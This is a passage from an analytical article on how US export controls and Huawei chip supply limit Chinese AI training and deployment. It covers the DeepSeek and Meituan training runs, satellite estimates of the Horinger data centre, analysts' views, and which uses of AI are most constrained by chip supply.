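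Companies may not be able to keep using Nvidia chips for training. Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein thought Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years, Tom's Hardware reported. DeepSeek's Liang has already told investors that training on more Chinese chips was a major priority and that Huawei might start delivering training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. DeepSeek also plans a large order of Huawei chips for a roughly one-gigawatt data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. The site could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028.

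### Ascend's record in training

DeepSeek reportedly tried and failed in 2025 to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 model, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Patel and colleagues also wrote that using Huawei chips had delayed training of DeepSeek's next model. When V4 came out in April 2026, Reuters reported that DeepSeek had done some of the model's training on Ascend chips, but Cunningham notes that this could mean later stages such as reinforcement learning. The Reuters report therefore isn't evidence that DeepSeek solved its earlier problems with pre-training.

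Meituan provides the best evidence that Chinese chips can do the whole job. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. A common approximation gives the amount of computing this took:

training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters per token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens, so the run took about 10²⁵ operations. Meituan said its chips had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which rules out the 910C and 950. Cunningham thinks they were probably 910Bs or similar chips and estimates that 50,000 of them would have taken about 33 days to train the model.

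Meituan also says it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model during the run. This would be impressive on so many chips, but outsiders can't check it, and Meituan hasn't disclosed how long the run took or how often machines failed. LongCat performs about as well as smaller American models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A company can evidently complete a large training run on Chinese chips, but none has shown it can train a leading model on them alone.

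*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) listed five models trained on Chinese chips by June 2026 and reported that more laboratories were trying to move earlier phases of training onto them. Cunningham estimates that a cluster of 50,000 950DTs could train a model the size of Kimi K3 in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The same number of GB300s could in theory do it in five days.

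### How large is the gap in late 2026?

The gap between Chinese and American models looks much smaller than the gap in computing power. In DeepSeek's tests, V4.1 Flash matched Claude Opus 5 on software engineering but fell far behind it on expert technical tasks. The measured gap can therefore be much larger on harder tests than on tests of common skills.

Liang's estimates of the time gap ranged from six months to two years, and he said DeepSeek was catching up with a twentieth of the computing power. These figures come from a leaked record of a private meeting. DeepSeek paused its fundraising after the remarks spread (Stanciuc, 2026, *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*), which suggests the record is broadly genuine. But Liang was asking investors for money to buy chips, so he had a reason to stress how much DeepSeek could do with few of them.

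Chinese developers still say that computing power holds back their models. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, rated M4 only 50 out of 100 in December 2026 and said limited computing power had been the main constraint in building it. Yan also said M4's efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months. MiniMax could serve the model efficiently on Huawei chips but couldn't make it as good as the company wanted.

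The largest data centres give a more direct comparison of capacity for training. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the computing power of Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, in four steps:

1. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and estimated how much heat those units could remove.
2. They used this to estimate how much power the computers could draw, which came to 286 megawatts for four buildings.
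3. They looked for signs that the buildings were running, such as vapour above the cooling towers and fans in motion. Three of the four were.
4. They used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside, assuming four months between sale and use.

The estimate for Horinger is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

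Horinger has about as much capacity as the world's largest AI data centre had in August 2024, so by this measure China is about two years behind. The gap may widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the capacity of the world's largest site keeps doubling every seven months, Horinger would then have about 3% of it.

This comparison is a poor guide to everyday use, because a chatbot service can combine many smaller sites. It also leaves out training capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad and any attempt to train one model across several sites. But it shows how widely China's chips are scattered, since Horinger, one of the country's largest AI sites, holds only about a tenth of the 910Cs Huawei has sold.

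### What analysts conclude

McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the controls are working and that China's shortage will get worse, because Chinese output of computing power grows linearly while demand grows exponentially. Huawei's rising prices fit this argument. But McGuire assumes that more advanced models drive demand for computing power, while V4.1 Flash and M4 show that developers can greatly reduce the computing power each answer needs.

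Barath Harithas, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), thinks national totals matter less than whether one Chinese laboratory can gather enough chips. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Harithas judged that China could match training runs on 100,000 chips and possibly keep up as American clusters grew to 500,000, but would fall behind once a single model needed millions of chips. Horinger supports the first part of this forecast, but no known Chinese site has kept pace with American clusters since. Harithas also warned that China might hide its largest clusters, for example inside industrial sites that already use a lot of power. Satellite searches make hiding them harder but can't rule it out.

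The best argument that the controls limit adoption as much as frontier training comes from an article for ChinaTalk by Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones that year but argued that America's much larger stock of chips would determine how far AI transformed the American economy. Even if two countries have equally good models, the one with far more chips can run far more agents. This argument is strong if each extra agent does valuable work. It is weaker for uses that need little computing, because China may already have enough for them. Liang's view that lower prices would add little demand also counts against it.

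SemiAnalysis attributes the limit to the supply of chips, above all HBM, rather than to Huawei's software. Epoch AI agrees about HBM but thinks immature software also keeps Ascend chips from reaching the performance on their data sheets. The DeepSeek service supports SemiAnalysis's view for inference, at least when very good engineers run the service. The evidence on training is mixed, since R2 reportedly failed and LongCat succeeded.

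Sceptics think the controls do less damage than chip comparisons suggest. leonliao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, argues that Huawei can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them with fast optical links and giving them larger pools of memory. Cunningham expects the controls to affect how Chinese companies design models more than whether they can build them.

Linking more chips into one system can compensate for weak chips, but not for a shortage of them. Huawei's entire estimated output for 2026 would fill only about 180 of its planned 8,192-chip systems. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, add that connecting so many chips forces Huawei to accept slower links between distant chips. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. The sceptics have a better case on inference than on training, because a company can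 run inference on separate systems and doesn't need to match the largest American cluster.

### Which uses depend most on scarce chips?

The shortage affects some uses of AI much more than others.

| Use | How tightly chips limit it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and search | Loosely | Fairly good: few public limits and a low estimated need for chips |
| Office and government work | Loosely on shared services, more tightly on private servers | Weak: mostly estimates |
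| Video generation | Moderately | Weak: few published figures |
| Coding agents | Tightly | Good: suspended sales, quotas and higher prices |
| Chinese companies' services abroad | Most tightly | Good: the remote access rule and Huawei's lack of chips to export |

Search needs more computing than plain chat because the model has to read the results. Suppose Doubao's 345 million monthly users each asked ten questions a day, and the model read 10,000 tokens of search results per question. A model with 40 billion active parameters would need about 80,000 chips to read the results and about 10,000 to write the answers. At the speed DeepSeek reported for V4.1 Flash, reading would take about 15,000 chips. Companies probably have enough chips for this, though they may use smaller models for free users.

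Most office and government work suits small models, and jobs such as summarising documents can wait until night. The need for chips rises sharply if organisations run models on their own servers to protect confidential data. Each would need at least four 950DTs with 96 GB of memory to run V4.1 Flash with some memory left for conversations. If 100,000 organisations did this, they would need at least 400,000 chips, more than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 950DT production in 2026. Most of those chips would be idle most of the time.

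Video generation depends more on arithmetic speed than generating text does, because a video model typically refines a whole clip over many passes. This puts Huawei at a larger disadvantage, since it trails by about five to one in arithmetic speed but two to one in memory bandwidth. The chip shortage hasn't stopped ByteDance from making Seedance, which Everlyn and colleagues consider the best video model in the world. The shortage is more likely to cause queues and higher prices, although customers who can wait for a clip can use cheaper capacity at night.

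Coding agents have faced the clearest limits, including Zhipu's cut in sales and Moonshot's suspension. Developers tend to want the best available model during working hours. Switching to V4.1 Flash would greatly reduce the computing each task needs, but its results on expert tasks suggest that some developers would get worse output. The controls limit both the chips available to run coding agents and the training of better agents.

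Chinese companies have the most trouble when they serve customers abroad from their own or rented chips. The remote access rule restricts which chips they can rent, and Huawei can't easily supply replacements. In September 2026 Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeded supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Foreign customers can still use Chinese open-weight models from other hosts, so the controls reduce Chinese companies' revenue abroad more than they reduce the use of Chinese models.
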